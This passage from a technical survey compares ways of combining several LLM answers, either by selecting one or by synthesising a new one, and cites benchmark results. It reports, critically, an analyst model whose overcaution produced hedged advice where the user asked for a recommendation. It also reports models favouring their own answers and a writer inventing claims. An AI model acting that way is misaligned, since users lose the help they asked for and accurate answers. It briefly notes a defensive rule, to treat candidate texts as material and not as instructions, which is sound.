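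The coordinator puts the candidates into a single prompt, usually with the question, a label for each candidate and instructions for using them. The instructions can favour choosing one candidate or combining several. In *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked the model to evaluate each proposed answer and then give one correct answer, combining candidates only if none was right. In *Compute as Teacher*, Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026) asked the model to find common themes, reconcile differences and keep the important ideas from every candidate. For mathematics, their model first summarises the candidates and points out contradictions, then writes a full solution with a final answer.

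The model writing the new answer generates it one token at a time, as it would for any other prompt. The candidates affect the answer only by changing how likely each token is, and no separate step merges them. The model may therefore weigh the candidates' arguments, or it may just repeat the most common answer.

The order of the candidates can also affect accuracy. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble*, gave a writer answers from the same five models in different orders. Putting the most accurate model last instead of first raised accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 points on three tests. When the candidates were in random order, telling the writer how accurate each model was raised accuracy by 4 to 5 points on two tests and lowered it by 2.4 points on the third.

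Accuracy can fall when extra candidates make the prompt longer. Qi and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter writer averaged 56.1 percent on five mathematics tests when it read five candidates, 59.1 percent with 15 and 56.8 percent with 20. Oracle accuracy kept rising over that range, so the writer was missing correct answers among its candidates.

### The main designs

*Mixture-of-Agents* (MoA), from 2024, repeats synthesis in layers. Several models answer the question in the first layer. Each model in the next layer reads the question and all of those answers, then writes its own improved version. After the last layer, one model writes the final answer. Six models, two layers and a final writer require 13 calls. If every answer has 1,000 tokens, the seven calls after the first layer process a total of 42,000 tokens of candidate answers.

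*Balancing Act* (Abdulaal, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested a two-layer version of MoA with six open-weight models. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following instructions, MoA had a win rate of 59.5 percent, against 51.3 percent for its best member. It beat the best member by 4.8 points on competition mathematics, but by only 0.2 to 1.4 points on four tests of school arithmetic and common sense. These models are now old, and on some tests the best member had little room to improve.

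*Self-MoA*, from 2025, replaces the mixture of models with several samples from one strong model. The model writing the new answer then gets no answers from weaker models, but the samples are more likely to share mistakes.

*Recursive Self-Aggregation*, also from 2025, keeps a population of candidates, draws small random groups from it, and has the model write one new answer from each group. No single prompt has to hold every candidate. The new answers replace the old population, and the process repeats for several rounds. At the end, the coordinator picks one answer at random or takes a vote.

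Suppose one of 16 candidates is right and the model writes 16 new answers, each from a random group of four. The right candidate appears in four groups on average. If the model answers correctly for more than a quarter of those groups, the average number of right answers rises above one. If it copied one of the four candidates at random, the average would stay at one, so repeated aggregation helps only if the model identifies right answers better than chance. A persuasive wrong answer can also spread if the model chooses it more often than chance.

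Designers can also train a model to write the new answer. Qi and colleagues trained small writers by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, 0.05 for a wrong answer in the required format and 0 otherwise. The candidates came from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that averaged 45.5 percent when it answered once. An untrained writer of the same size, told to follow the majority, scored 43.8 percent from five candidates. The trained 3-billion-parameter writer scored 56.1 percent, close to the oracle's 59.7 percent.

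That skill didn't transfer reliably. On MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the same trained writer scored 39.8 percent, below the 43.6 percent for a single answer. A version first trained on worked examples scored 50.4 percent. A designer who trains a writer on mathematics should test it again before using it for anything else.

A *council* splits synthesis into stages. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a design in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 first answer a research question separately. An analyst, Grok 4.6, then writes notes on the question's requirements and on the candidates' claims, agreements, conflicts, calculations and sources, ending with an outline. In a separate call, Grok writes the final answer from the question and the notes, without seeing the candidates.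 Wu and colleagues also tell Grok to treat the texts it receives as material, not as instructions, as a basic precaution against a malicious candidate.

*Sample, Align, Synthesize* (Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues, 2025) introduces *ConGrs*, a method that leaves more of the work to an ordinary program. The program lines up several answers with an algorithm that biologists use to compare protein sequences. Passages that appear in every answer serve as fixed points, and a second model groups the differing passages between them by meaning. The program keeps passages that appear in at least a chosen share of the answers, and the second model corrects the grammar. For mathematics, where cutting and joining passages could break an argument, ConGrs instead marks the places where solutions diverge. The model checks for errors there, discards faulty solutions and writes a new one from the rest.

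### How much of synthesis is selection

Qi and colleagues checked whether their writer's final answers already appeared among the five candidates. The table shows percentages of all questions in three of their tests. The last two columns cover questions on which at least one candidate was right but the writer was wrong.

| Test | Right, copied | Right, not found among candidates | Wrong, copied | Wrong, new answer |
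|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.7 | 5.5 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| MATH | 75.6 | 3.6 | 6.6 | 1.2 |
| Olympiad problems | 34.9 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 2.4 |

Between 88 and 95 percent of the right answers were copied from a candidate. Even the second column overstates how often the writer found something new. Qi and colleagues read those cases and found that most were formatting problems, in which their program had failed to extract an answer from the candidates.

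The writer's text also suggested that it was selecting an answer more than reasoning toward one. After reinforcement learning, it often filled the space for its reasoning with the words "reasoning process here", copied from the instructions, and then gave an answer. A version trained without that space was only slightly less accurate.

To test whether the writer could do more than copy, Qi and colleagues removed the last 10 percent of every candidate, including the final answer. Average accuracy fell from 56.1 to 34.5 percent. The version that had also learned from worked examples fell less, from 54.8 to 47.1 percent, and still got 90 percent of the school arithmetic questions right. Copying final answers would have scored zero, so the writer could continue a calculation. But this is much easier than repairing a wrong solution, because the candidates still contained most of the working.

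Jayalath and colleagues offer better evidence of repair. For each of 500 competition problems, they had a small model write a new answer from eight of its own solutions. The new answer differed from the majority's on 4.8 percent of problems for Qwen 3 4B and 7.4 percent for Gemma 3 4B. When the two answers differed, the new one was right 86 percent of the time for Qwen and 82 percent for Gemma. These rates imply that writing a new answer was more accurate than majority vote by at least 3.5 percentage points for Qwen and 4.7 for Gemma. In their separate comparison of methods, however, the gain was 5 points for Qwen and only 1 for Gemma, so the Gemma figure may be too favourable.

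A right answer that differs from the majority's could still come from a minority candidate. On about 1 percent of questions, though, synthesis was right when all eight candidates were wrong, which no selector could achieve. One of these problems defines F(z) = (z + i)/(z − i), starts from z₀ = 1/137 + i and applies F 2,002 times. The first step is

z₁ = (1/137 + 2i)/(1/137) = 1 + 274i

One candidate set up this division correctly but left an extra 137 in the denominator. Another did not multiply the first term by 137 and got 1/137 + 274i. The writer kept the correct set-up, fixed the arithmetic and got 1 + 274i. Applying F three times returns the starting number, and 2,002 is one more than a multiple of three, so 1 + 274i is also the final answer.

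The writer might have solved such problems simply because it had another attempt. Jayalath and colleagues tested this by giving Qwen one candidate instead of eight. Its accuracy was 80 percent, compared with 79 percent for the candidate alone and 85 percent when Qwen had all eight. Most of the improvement therefore came from the extra candidates.

For short answers, then, a writer helps mainly by finding a correct candidate, and only slightly by repairing wrong ones. The 1 percent figure comes from models with 4 billion parameters. Current models may repair more, but they also leave fewer questions on which every candidate is wrong.

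### Which candidates help the writer

The best candidates for a writer aren't always the most accurate ones. Suppose that one panel consists of five answers from a single model, which are all right on 60 percent of questions and all wrong on the rest. A second panel uses different models. Two of its answers are right on 60 percent of questions and three are right on the other 40 percent, so its average accuracy is only 48 percent. The result depends on how the writer uses the answers:

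| | Writer that can judge the reasoning | Writer that follows the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Right when no candidate is right | 5% | 5% |
| Right when two of five are right | 70% | 15% |
| Right when three of five are right | 85% | 85% |
| Right when all five are right | 98% | 98% |
| Overall with the single-model panel | 61% | 61% |
| Overall with the mixed panel | 76% | 43% |

The mixed panel is much better for the first writer and much worse for the second. A designer can estimate these rates by testing the writer on pilot questions for which the number of correct candidate answers is known.

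Zhang and colleagues build the panel of candidates one model at a time. At each step they try adding each model, measure the writer's accuracy on 400 questions with known answers, and keep the best addition. Filling five places from eight models this way takes 16,000 calls to the writer. They compared this method with simpler rules on competition problems turned into multiple-choice questions (labelled AIME below), yes-or-no questions about cause and effect (CLadder), and MMLU-Pro. Each model could answer with any of five prompts.

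| Candidates given to the writer | AIME | CLadder | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five answers from the most accurate model | 34.9% | 78.6% | 72.2% |
| The five most accurate model-and-prompt pairs | 37.7% | 77.7% | 74.6% |
| Each model's best prompt | 58.0% | 75.7% | 73.7% |
| An accurate start, then the most disagreement | 48.3% | 74.2% | 68.3% |
| Five chosen by testing with the writer | 65.4% | 81.2% | 73.8% |
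| All 40 answers, shortened to fit | 65.8% | 80.1% | 72.4% |

The tested panel had a clear advantage over the most accurate candidates on AIME and a smaller one on CLadder, but not on MMLU-Pro. Giving the writer all 40 answers worked about as well on AIME and needed no search, but would make every live question much more expensive to answer. Zhang and colleagues also tried choosing the panel by how well its answers jointly predicted the right one. Choosing this way needed no calls to the writer, and the resulting panels scored 61.1, 76.2 and 75.5 percent. The models were older and answered without first writing out their reasoning, so the sizes of these gaps may not apply to current systems.

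The first row corresponds roughly to Self-MoA and the third to the original MoA. Mixing models scored 23 points higher on AIME, resampling one model scored 3 points higher on CLadder, and the two methods were close on MMLU-Pro. Abdulaal and colleagues also found that the best amount of variety depends on the task. Removing the two answers that differed most from the rest raised MoA's score on competition mathematics by 1.1 points and lowered its AlpacaEval win rate by 0.8 points.

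Therefore, neither mixing answers from several models nor resampling one model is always better. Resampling is sensible to try first when one model is far ahead of the others, because it avoids adding weak answers. Mixing is more promising when several models are similarly strong and the model writing the new answer can tell which argument is sound.

### Evidence from long answers

Long answers give the model writing the final answer more to combine, because one candidate may have the best figures and another the best explanation. Wu and colleagues tested this on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks with 3,934 grading criteria. The models had to answer from memory, and DeepSeek Flash graded the answers. In *direct fusion*, Grok read the three candidates and wrote the final answer in one call.

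| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Council | 71.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.5 |
| Direct fusion | 69.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.6 |
| Grok 4.6 without candidates | 50.2 |

The candidates improved Grok's answers by about 20 points, but the council scored only 0.5 points higher than Claude alone. The 95 percent interval for that difference runs from −0.7 to 1.6, so the test doesn't show that a user with access to Claude would gain anything by using the council. Still, the council's answer beat all three candidates on 42 of the 100 tasks, where selecting a candidate could not have done as well.

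Wu and colleagues also checked which of the candidates' strengths were still present in the new answer. They counted a criterion as met if an answer scored at least 3 out of 4 on it.

| Candidates that met the criterion | Number of criteria | Met by council | Met by direct fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1,585 | 99.1% | 97.4% |
| Two | 582 | 85.7% | 79.6% |
| One | 419 | 51.1% | 43.7% |
| None | 933 | 2.3% | 2.4% |

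The council and direct fusion both kept nearly everything that all three candidates covered, lost about half of what only one covered, and added very little of their own. The council kept more than direct fusion did, whether one, two or all three candidates had covered a point.

The extra stage may not be the reason for that. All the council's answers came from a version of Grok labelled grok-4.6-build, but 32 of the direct-fusion answers came from one labelled grok-4.6. On the 68 tasks with matching labels, direct fusion scored 1.7 points higher. The council's overall lead of 1.9 points therefore comes entirely from the other 32 tasks, on which it led by an average of about 9.4 points. A difference between the two versions could explain this, and it could also have affected the 51.1 and 43.7 percent figures. The council used three times as many output tokens as direct fusion after the candidates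 were ready.

OpenRouter, whose commercial router is described in the section on routing, reported larger gains when it launched Fusion in June 2026. Fusion sends a request to several models, each of which can search the web. A judge model lists points of consensus, contradictions, gaps and unique insights, and another call writes the answer. The results, reported by Thomas in *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion*, come from OpenRouter's test of its own product. Like Wu and colleagues, OpenRouter used the DRACO tasks, but with web access and a different judge, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

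| Models, with Claude Opus 4.8 writing the fused answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 58.8 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro alone | 60.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 alone | 65.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7 |
| Opus 4.8 twice | 65.5 |
| Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | 67.6 |
| Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.3 |
| Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 | 69.0 |

The Fable results cover only 93 tasks, because the model's content filters blocked the other seven.

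Fusing two Opus runs added 6.7 points over Opus alone, and replacing one of them with GPT-5.5 added another 2.1, so about three-quarters of the total gain required no second model. Thomas attributes much of this to the synthesis step, but two runs also make more searches and find more sources. Thomas suggests that Opus alone might have scored higher with a larger allowance for tool use. Comparing the fused system with a single Opus run given the same total allowance would separate the benefit of synthesis from that of extra research.

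Fusion may have gained more over its best member than the council did partly because its candidates were more evenly matched. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored nearly the same, whereas Claude Opus 5 scored about 6 points higher than the council's next-best candidate. A writer that reads one strong answer and two weaker ones has more ways to make the strong one worse.

Smaller models also benefit on long answers. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded on doctors' criteria, Jayalath and colleagues' synthesis raised the scores of three models by 3 to 6 points over a single answer. Ghosh and colleagues report that, for biographies, ConGrs improved factual precision, the share of claims that are true, by up to 31 percent over the average answer.

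### Synthesis during an agent's task

An agent can use synthesis at each step instead of only at the end. LiteLLM, another vendor, tested this in *Model Fusion*. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 each propose what to do next, and Fable writes the action that the agent takes. The fused system solved 14 of 21 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, and Fable alone solved 9. The fused system solved six tasks that Fable alone failed, and failed one that Fable alone solved. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight.

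The fused system cost $91.64, compared with $67.13 for Fable alone. It needed fewer steps (169 instead of 395), and the cost per solved task fell from $7.46 to $6.55. Opus and Kimi accounted for only $21.27 of the total. Fable cost more than it had alone because it both proposed an action and wrote the final one at almost every step. Using a cheaper model to write the final action would therefore probably save more than removing models from the panel.

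Opus 5 alone may have been a better baseline than Fable. In LiteLLM's earlier router test on the same 21 tasks, it solved 16 for $19.74. LiteLLM warns against comparing the two tests because their configurations differed, so a designer would want to test Opus alone under the new configuration before paying for fusion.

### What can go wrong

The council's results show how easily a writer drops a point that only one candidate makes. Some methods drop such points on purpose. Suppose ConGrs takes five of a model's answers and keeps passages that appear in at least three. A fact that the model includes in 80 percent of its answers is kept 94 percent of the time. A false claim that appears in 20 percent of answers is kept 6 percent of the time, but a true detail that appears in 30 percent is kept only 16 percent of the time. Lowering the threshold to two answers would keep that detail 47 percent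 of the time and the false claim 26 percent of the time. Frequency can't show whether a rare claim is true, so the writer should have to list each claim that only one candidate makes and give a reason for keeping or dropping it.

Merging contradictory answers can produce one worse than either original. If one candidate gives employment in steel fabrication and another gives it for all metalworking, their average describes neither industry. In Wu and colleagues' task on New Zealand's steel market, the analyst's notes on conflicting project quantities included the warning "Do not combine into a false average without stating methods." The final answer combined one candidate's employment table with another's suggestions for estimating missing data, and included a statement that the table was not official. It scored 88.1, compared with 81.7 for the best candidate.

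Too much caution can also make a new answer worse. For a question about insurance for investigative journalists, the analyst excluded any ranking of insurers that didn't compare policy wording. The final answer gave conditional advice, with repeated doubts about whether the budget was enough. It scored 57.4, lower than all three candidates (57.5, 61.0 and 65.8). The caution may have been justified, but the user had asked for a recommendation.

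A writer can also make claims that appear in no candidate. On four of 40 competition problems, Qi and colleagues' writer gave a wrong answer that no candidate had given, even though at least one candidate was correct. An invented figure in a long report is harder to notice. A program can give a reviewer a short list of the numbers, names and citations in the final text that appear in no candidate. This won't catch a real figure attached to the wrong year, or a false conclusion drawn from true statements.

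Synthesis makes it harder to trace a claim to its origin, especially when one sentence combines a number from one candidate with a source from another. vLLM's *Beyond One Model* (2026), which describes a fusion system for an open-source router, recommends recording which models took part and what happened. That record helps an engineer reconstruct a run, but it doesn't show which model supplied each claim. The council's notes come closer to showing this because the analyst labels claims by candidate. The coordinator should save those labels and the original candidates even if the user sees only the final text.

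Finally, the writer can't start until the candidates are ready. If three models run in parallel and take 40, 60 and 90 seconds, and the writer takes 30, the user waits 120 seconds. Thomas says Fusion takes two to three times as long as a standard call. In LiteLLM's test, the median step took 30 seconds with fusion instead of 6, and fusion lost only one task, because of a timeout. Wu and colleagues' council took 480 seconds for its two Grok calls, compared with 142 for direct fusion. A time limit on the candidates can keep one slow model from delaying the answer, but it may exclude the only correct candidate.

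## Selection against synthesis on the same candidates

A judge's pick and a newly written answer can be compared fairly only if both come from the same candidates. Otherwise, one method may do better just because it had better candidates. Several recent studies keep the candidates fixed and change only the last step. Some find that selection works much better and others that synthesis does, and differences in their set-ups explain much of the disagreement.

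### How good a selector has to be

If M is the average accuracy of the pool's members and O is oracle accuracy, a selector of quality s captures that share of the gap between them, so its accuracy is

M + s × (O − M)

Selection is worthwhile only if this is higher than B, the accuracy of the best single model. Setting the two equal and solving for s gives the break-even value:

s* = (B − M)/(O − M)

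*When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) derives this threshold and calls the problem it describes the selection bottleneck. In the three-model example from the first section, s* is (76 − 71.3)/(90 − 71.3), or 0.25. The majority vote scores 74, which gives it an s of about 0.14, so it loses to model A. This is the same test as the 65 percent rule for disputed questions, but s* also works for answers graded on a scale instead of simply marked right or wrong.

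The table applies the formula to three tests from earlier sections. The figures for research tasks are average grades, not percentages of right answers.

| Pool | Average member | Best member | Oracle | s* | s reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-model example | 71.3 | 76.0 | 90.0 | 0.25 | 0.14 (majority vote) |
| Software fixes, three models | 76.1 | 76.8 | 84.4 | 0.08 | 0.25 (judge) |
| LLMRouterBench, 20 small models | 48.8 | 68.0 | 91.6 | 0.45 | 0.54 (best router) |
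| Research tasks, three models | 66.0 | 70.5 | 72.4 | 0.71 | 0.78 (council) |

The threshold for a selector to beat the best single model is low when the models are evenly matched. The three models that fixed software had nearly the same success rate, so even a mediocre judge could beat the best of them. On the research tasks, which come from Wu and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 was so far ahead that a selector would have to capture 71 percent of the available gap to match it. The true threshold may be higher, because the oracle there picks the candidate with the highest grade, and some of those grades were probably too high by chance.

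The council writes new answers, so its 0.78 means only that its answers scored as well as those of a selector with s = 0.78. A model that writes new answers can also have an equivalent s above 1, if its answers are better than the best candidate, or below 0, if they are worse than the average one.

A designer has to measure s on the actual pool, because a judge that easily separates strong answers from weak ones may do little better than chance among three equally polished ones.

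### A large win for selection

Maryanskyy and colleagues compared selection and synthesis on 42 open-ended tasks, six each in coding, creative writing, ethics and policy, mathematics and logic, reasoning, science, and summarising. In the main comparison, Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered the task, and one of three methods produced the final answer:

- A panel of Claude Sonnet, GPT-5-mini and a DeepSeek model compared the candidates in pairs and returned the winner.
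- The three models that had written the candidates each voted for the best one.
- Claude Sonnet read the three candidates and wrote an answer that blended them.

The score is how often judges preferred the final answer to a single answer from Opus. Ties count as half, so 0.5 means no better than Opus. The panel that made the picks also did the original scoring, and two models that were not involved then repeated the scoring.

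| Candidates from | Last step | Win rate, original panel | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini | Panel's pick | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini | Vote by the three models | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini | Synthesis by Sonnet | 0.179 | 0.312 |
| Opus three times | Panel's pick | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Opus, Gemini, Haiku | Panel's pick | 0.929 | 0.726 |

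On the original scores, the pick beat synthesis on all 42 tasks, and Maryanskyy and colleagues advise designers to select instead of synthesising.

The original scores unfairly favor the pick, because the same panel chose the answer it preferred and then judged whether that answer was better than Opus's. Under independent judges, the pick's lead over Opus shrank by almost two-thirds, and the gap between picking and synthesis halved. The vote suggests the same problem. Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro should be at least as good at judging as the models on the panel, but the answers they chose scored 0.496, while the panel's choices scored 0.810. Under independent judges, the difference was only about 0.1. Self-preference could explain some of that, since the vote is tied when all three models choose their own answers, and the system broke ties at random.

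The panel's members also disagreed about how good the selected answers were. Sonnet gave them a win rate of 0.958, GPT-5-mini 0.756 and the DeepSeek model 0.595. The three models' average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.095, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But all three gave the synthesized answers a low win rate, including Sonnet, which wrote them and gave them 0.234. Models tend to favour their own writing, so Sonnet's low score is good evidence that the synthesized answers were poor.

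This result is weaker evidence against synthesis in general. Only one model, Sonnet, wrote the new answers, and it did so in a single round. Sonnet is from a cheaper tier than Opus, which was both one of the candidates and the baseline. The test therefore measured whether Sonnet can improve on Opus's answer by rewriting it together with two others. A stronger writer might have done better, and so might one told to adopt the best candidate when blending would make it worse.

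Maryanskyy and colleagues explain the result by assuming that synthesis has an s of about zero, because it blends the candidates instead of choosing among them. The previous section gives reasons to doubt this. Qi and colleagues' trained writer copied most of its right answers from a candidate, and Wu and colleagues' council did as well as a good selector. The 42-task experiment didn't measure the candidates' average quality or the oracle's, so the writer's s can't be calculated from it. The only estimate of s*, 0.57, comes from an eight-task pilot.

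Using Opus as the baseline also weakens the case for selection, because the judges may have preferred GPT-5.4 or Gemini. If so, always returning the preferred model's answer might have scored as well as the panel's picks.

The highest win rate came from replacing GPT-5.4 with Claude Haiku, a cheaper and weaker model. Maryanskyy and colleagues suggest that a weak answer makes the best one easier to spot, but they hadn't planned this comparison. The experiment also can't separate the effect of adding Haiku from the effect of removing GPT-5.4.

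### Wins for synthesis in writing and translation

Khairi, D'souza and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Making, not Taking, the Best of N*. In their method, Fusion-of-N, they prompt a model to compare the candidates' strengths and weaknesses and then write one answer that combines the best parts. They compared fusion with selection on the same five answers per prompt, generated by either Aya Expanse (8 billion parameters) or Command A (111 billion). Command A wrote the fused answers. The selector was a reward model developed at Cohere, where the team works, that led a public ranking of multilingual reward models.

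GPT-4o compared the fused and selected answers with Gemini 2.5 Pro's on difficult open-ended prompts in 11 languages. Fusion's win rate averaged 8.0 points higher than selection's when the candidates came from Aya and 3.8 points higher when they came from Command A.

The second figure is the fairer comparison because the same model, Command A, wrote both the candidates and the final answer. With Aya, the reward model could only choose among answers from an 8-billion-parameter model, while fusion let a model 14 times as large revise them. In a text comparison on a small sample, more than 80 percent of the fused text matched passages in Aya's answers, but the larger model still decided what to keep and what to correct. With Command A, fusion did better than the reward model's pick in nine languages and worse in Chinese and Arabic.

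The translation results are harder to attribute to a weak selector. Command A translated English texts into ten languages, and an automatic metric scored the translations against reference translations. Fusion scored higher than the selected candidate in all ten languages. In German, Russian and Chinese, its average score was also higher than the average for the best of the five candidates for each text, so no selector could have matched it. In the other seven languages, a perfect selector would have done better than fusion.

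Fusion also did well on a set of geography questions with known answers. Five different models supplied the candidates, and the fused answers were right 58.6 percent of the time, compared with 49.8 percent for the answers the reward model selected and 48.9 percent for the most accurate of the five models. Command A, which wrote the fused answers, was the least accurate of the five at 40.5 percent, so a model can write better answers from a set of candidates than it can alone. However, the reward model may have been bad at scoring geographical facts. Khairi and colleagues also don't report a majority vote, which might have produced much of the same gain if the writer mostly followed answers that several models shared.

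On school mathematics, by contrast, picking one answer beat fusion, averaging 92.3 percent across seven languages against 91.5. Each language had 250 problems, so the difference is about two problems per language. The oracle averaged 93.8 percent, so a better selector could have gained at most 1.5 points. Khairi and colleagues suggest that fusion may be less suited to questions with one fixed answer, or that fusing answers to them takes specialised training.

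### One model in both roles

Comparing a reward model's selections with a writer's answers also compares two different kinds of model. Khairi and colleagues avoided this by having each fusing model also act as a judge, scoring every candidate from 1 to 5. They tested Gemma models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and Command A. The small models were more useful as judges than as writers. At the largest size, the writer did better than the judge, and replacing the 27-billion-parameter Gemma with Command A raised the fused answers' win rate by 5.5 points. Whole-number scores often tie, so a judge that reads the candidates together might have matched the writer up to a larger model size.

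Meng and Zhang (2026), in *ODSA*, ran that stricter test. They took several answers to each question from one model and had the same model condense each answer's reasoning into numbered steps. For selection, a model read all the steps in one call, worked through the problem and named the best candidate. For synthesis, also in one call, it did the same but gave its own answer instead of naming a candidate. The test used 50 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, and ran each question three times with different random seeds.

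| Method | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 42.7% | 45.3% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote | 44.7% | 49.3% | 65.3% |
| Picking a candidate | 37.3% | 53.3% | 74.7% |
| Writing a new answer | 60.7% | 52.7% | 69.3% |
| ODSA | 60.7% | 50.0% | 75.3% |

A formatting failure caused most of synthesis's large lead over selection with Gemma. When asked to choose a candidate, Gemma often replied in prose, and the program took the first number in the reply as its choice, which explains how selection could do worse than a single answer. The test therefore doesn't show how well Gemma can select. Synthesis was still valuable there, since it beat Gemma's majority vote by 16 points.

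For GPT-OSS, selection and synthesis differ by one answer out of 150. For DeepSeek, selection was right eight more times out of 150, which is suggestive but weak evidence with only 50 questions.

Meng and Zhang also report how often each method returned a right answer when the pool contained one. Those rates imply that the candidates included a right answer on about 94 percent of the questions for DeepSeek and about 72 percent for GPT-OSS. That makes s about 0.40 for DeepSeek's picks and 0.23 for its new answers, and about 0.3 for both methods with GPT-OSS. All the candidates for a question came from one model, so s* is zero and any positive s is a gain over a single call. Both methods left most of the gap to the oracle open.

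The last row of the table is Meng and Zhang's own system, which writes new candidates and then selects among the old and new ones. A coordinating model never answers the question itself. At each turn, it chooses whether to ask a worker for a new solution using a particular approach, ask a worker to compare several candidates and write a better one, or propose a candidate as final. A checking call then tries to refute the proposed answer, given only that answer and the question. If it refutes the proposal, the checker's own answer joins the pool and the work continues. Between 49 and 77 percent of the system's final answers came from a worker's comparison of candidates.

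ODSA gained an average of 9.0 points over a single answer across the three models and two benchmarks, the second of which is a set of programming problems. Writing a new answer gained 7.4 points and picking an existing one gained 2.4. If Gemma's results are left out because of the formatting failure, the gains are 5.5 points for ODSA, 4.5 for writing and 5.7 for picking, so picking, the simplest method, did slightly better than ODSA, the most elaborate. All three methods cost about the same, and ODSA cost 9 to 22 times as much as a single answer.

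With GPT-OSS, when the candidate answers included a right one, ODSA returned a right answer 81 percent of the time, the highest rate among these methods. But its candidates included a right answer on only about 62 percent of the questions, about ten points less than when the model answered each question repeatedly. The coordinator's instructions to the workers may be the cause, because accuracy rose by 7.3 points when Meng and Zhang removed them. With DeepSeek, however, removing them lowered accuracy by 3.3 points.

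### How many of the candidates are right

An overall score does not show when each method works. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (Farmanfarmaian, 2026) separated these situations by building sets of four candidates with a known number of right answers. The problems came from two mathematics competitions, and Qwen3-4B wrote both the candidates and the new answers. As a control, the same model solved each problem again without seeing the candidates.

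| Right candidates among the four | New answer after reading them | Fresh attempt | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

When every candidate was wrong, the writer still found the right answer 15.5 percent of the time, which no selector could do. But the model did much better when it hadn't seen the candidates. So when synthesis is right although every candidate was wrong, as Jayalath and colleagues found on about 1 percent of all questions, some of the successes may come from the extra attempt rather than from combining ideas. Reading wrong candidates may even make success less likely.

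One reason is that the writer tends to repeat what it has read. On one competition, 84.5 percent of its wrong answers matched a candidate's answer, compared with 37.1 percent of the wrong answers from fresh attempts, which could match only by coincidence. The writer also did less work of its own, generating about 1,700 tokens per answer compared with 8,300 for a fresh attempt. Replacing the candidates with solutions to unrelated problems still left accuracy 16 points below that of a fresh attempt, so the candidates' content is only part of the problem.

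Synthesis was most useful when exactly one candidate was right. The writer found that answer far more often than the vote did. When two or more were right, the vote scored higher, although the difference came from only 14 problems and could be due to chance. The vote also needed no further model call.

The best method therefore depends on how often each situation occurs. Suppose none of the four candidates is right on 20 percent of questions, one is right on 20 percent, and two or more are right on 60 percent. At the rates in the table, a new answer is right 69.8 percent of the time and the vote 60.7 percent. If the shares are 5, 5 and 90 percent, a new answer is right 84.0 percent of the time and the vote 87.2 percent. A designer can estimate these shares by counting right candidates on a pilot set, but should measure the writer's rates again, because the rates in the table come from one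 small model on 60 problems. Farmanfarmaian also cut each candidate off at its first answer, which may have removed later corrections.

### Answers that divide into parts

Synthesis can combine candidates only if they contain useful parts that fit together. Farmanfarmaian tested this with made-up problems whose answer was the sum of two numbers. One candidate had the first number and another had the second, but both gave the wrong total. The writer solved 77 percent of these problems after reading the candidates and none without them. Real competition problems rarely divide so neatly, and two half-finished proofs may use different methods.

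*Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared two versions of an agent that reads the records of several earlier runs. One version picked the best run's answer, and the other wrote a new one. Synthesis did much better on open-ended research, where different runs had different strengths. The difference was smaller on searches for a single fact, because most runs were clearly right or clearly wrong.

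*TRACE* (2026) found that selection was slightly more accurate than synthesis, by 1.2 to 1.6 points, on search tasks of that second kind. It trained a compact selector to choose among an agent's runs and compared it with Qwen3-32B, which read all the runs and wrote an answer. Only the selector was trained for the task, which may explain part of its lead.

When an answer is a list, a program may be able to combine the candidates without a model. In *Token Optimization and Context Window Management in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Shamay, 2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 identified important items in batches of workplace messages, five times per batch. The same model then either picked the best of the five lists or wrote a merged one. A third method kept every item that appeared in any of the five lists.

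When the model merged the lists, its recall (the share of important items found) was 0.073 below that of the union and 0.048 below that of the best single list. It tended to drop items that appeared in only one list, much as Wu and colleagues' council lost points made by only one candidate. After Shamay changed the instructions to favour recall, the model came within 0.002 of the union but didn't beat it. The messages came from one person's work over one week, and Shamay alone decided which ones were important.

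The union's recall is at least as high as that of any single list, because it contains everything in all of them, but it also contains all their mistakes. Suppose 10 of 100 messages are important, and each list independently includes an important message 60 percent of the time and an unimportant one 5 percent of the time. The table shows what a program would keep on average.

| Rule | Important messages kept | Unimportant messages kept |
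|---|---|---|
| One list | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| In at least one of five lists | 9.9 | 20.4 |
| In at least two of five | 9.1 | 2.0 |
| In at least three of five | 6.8 | 0.1 |

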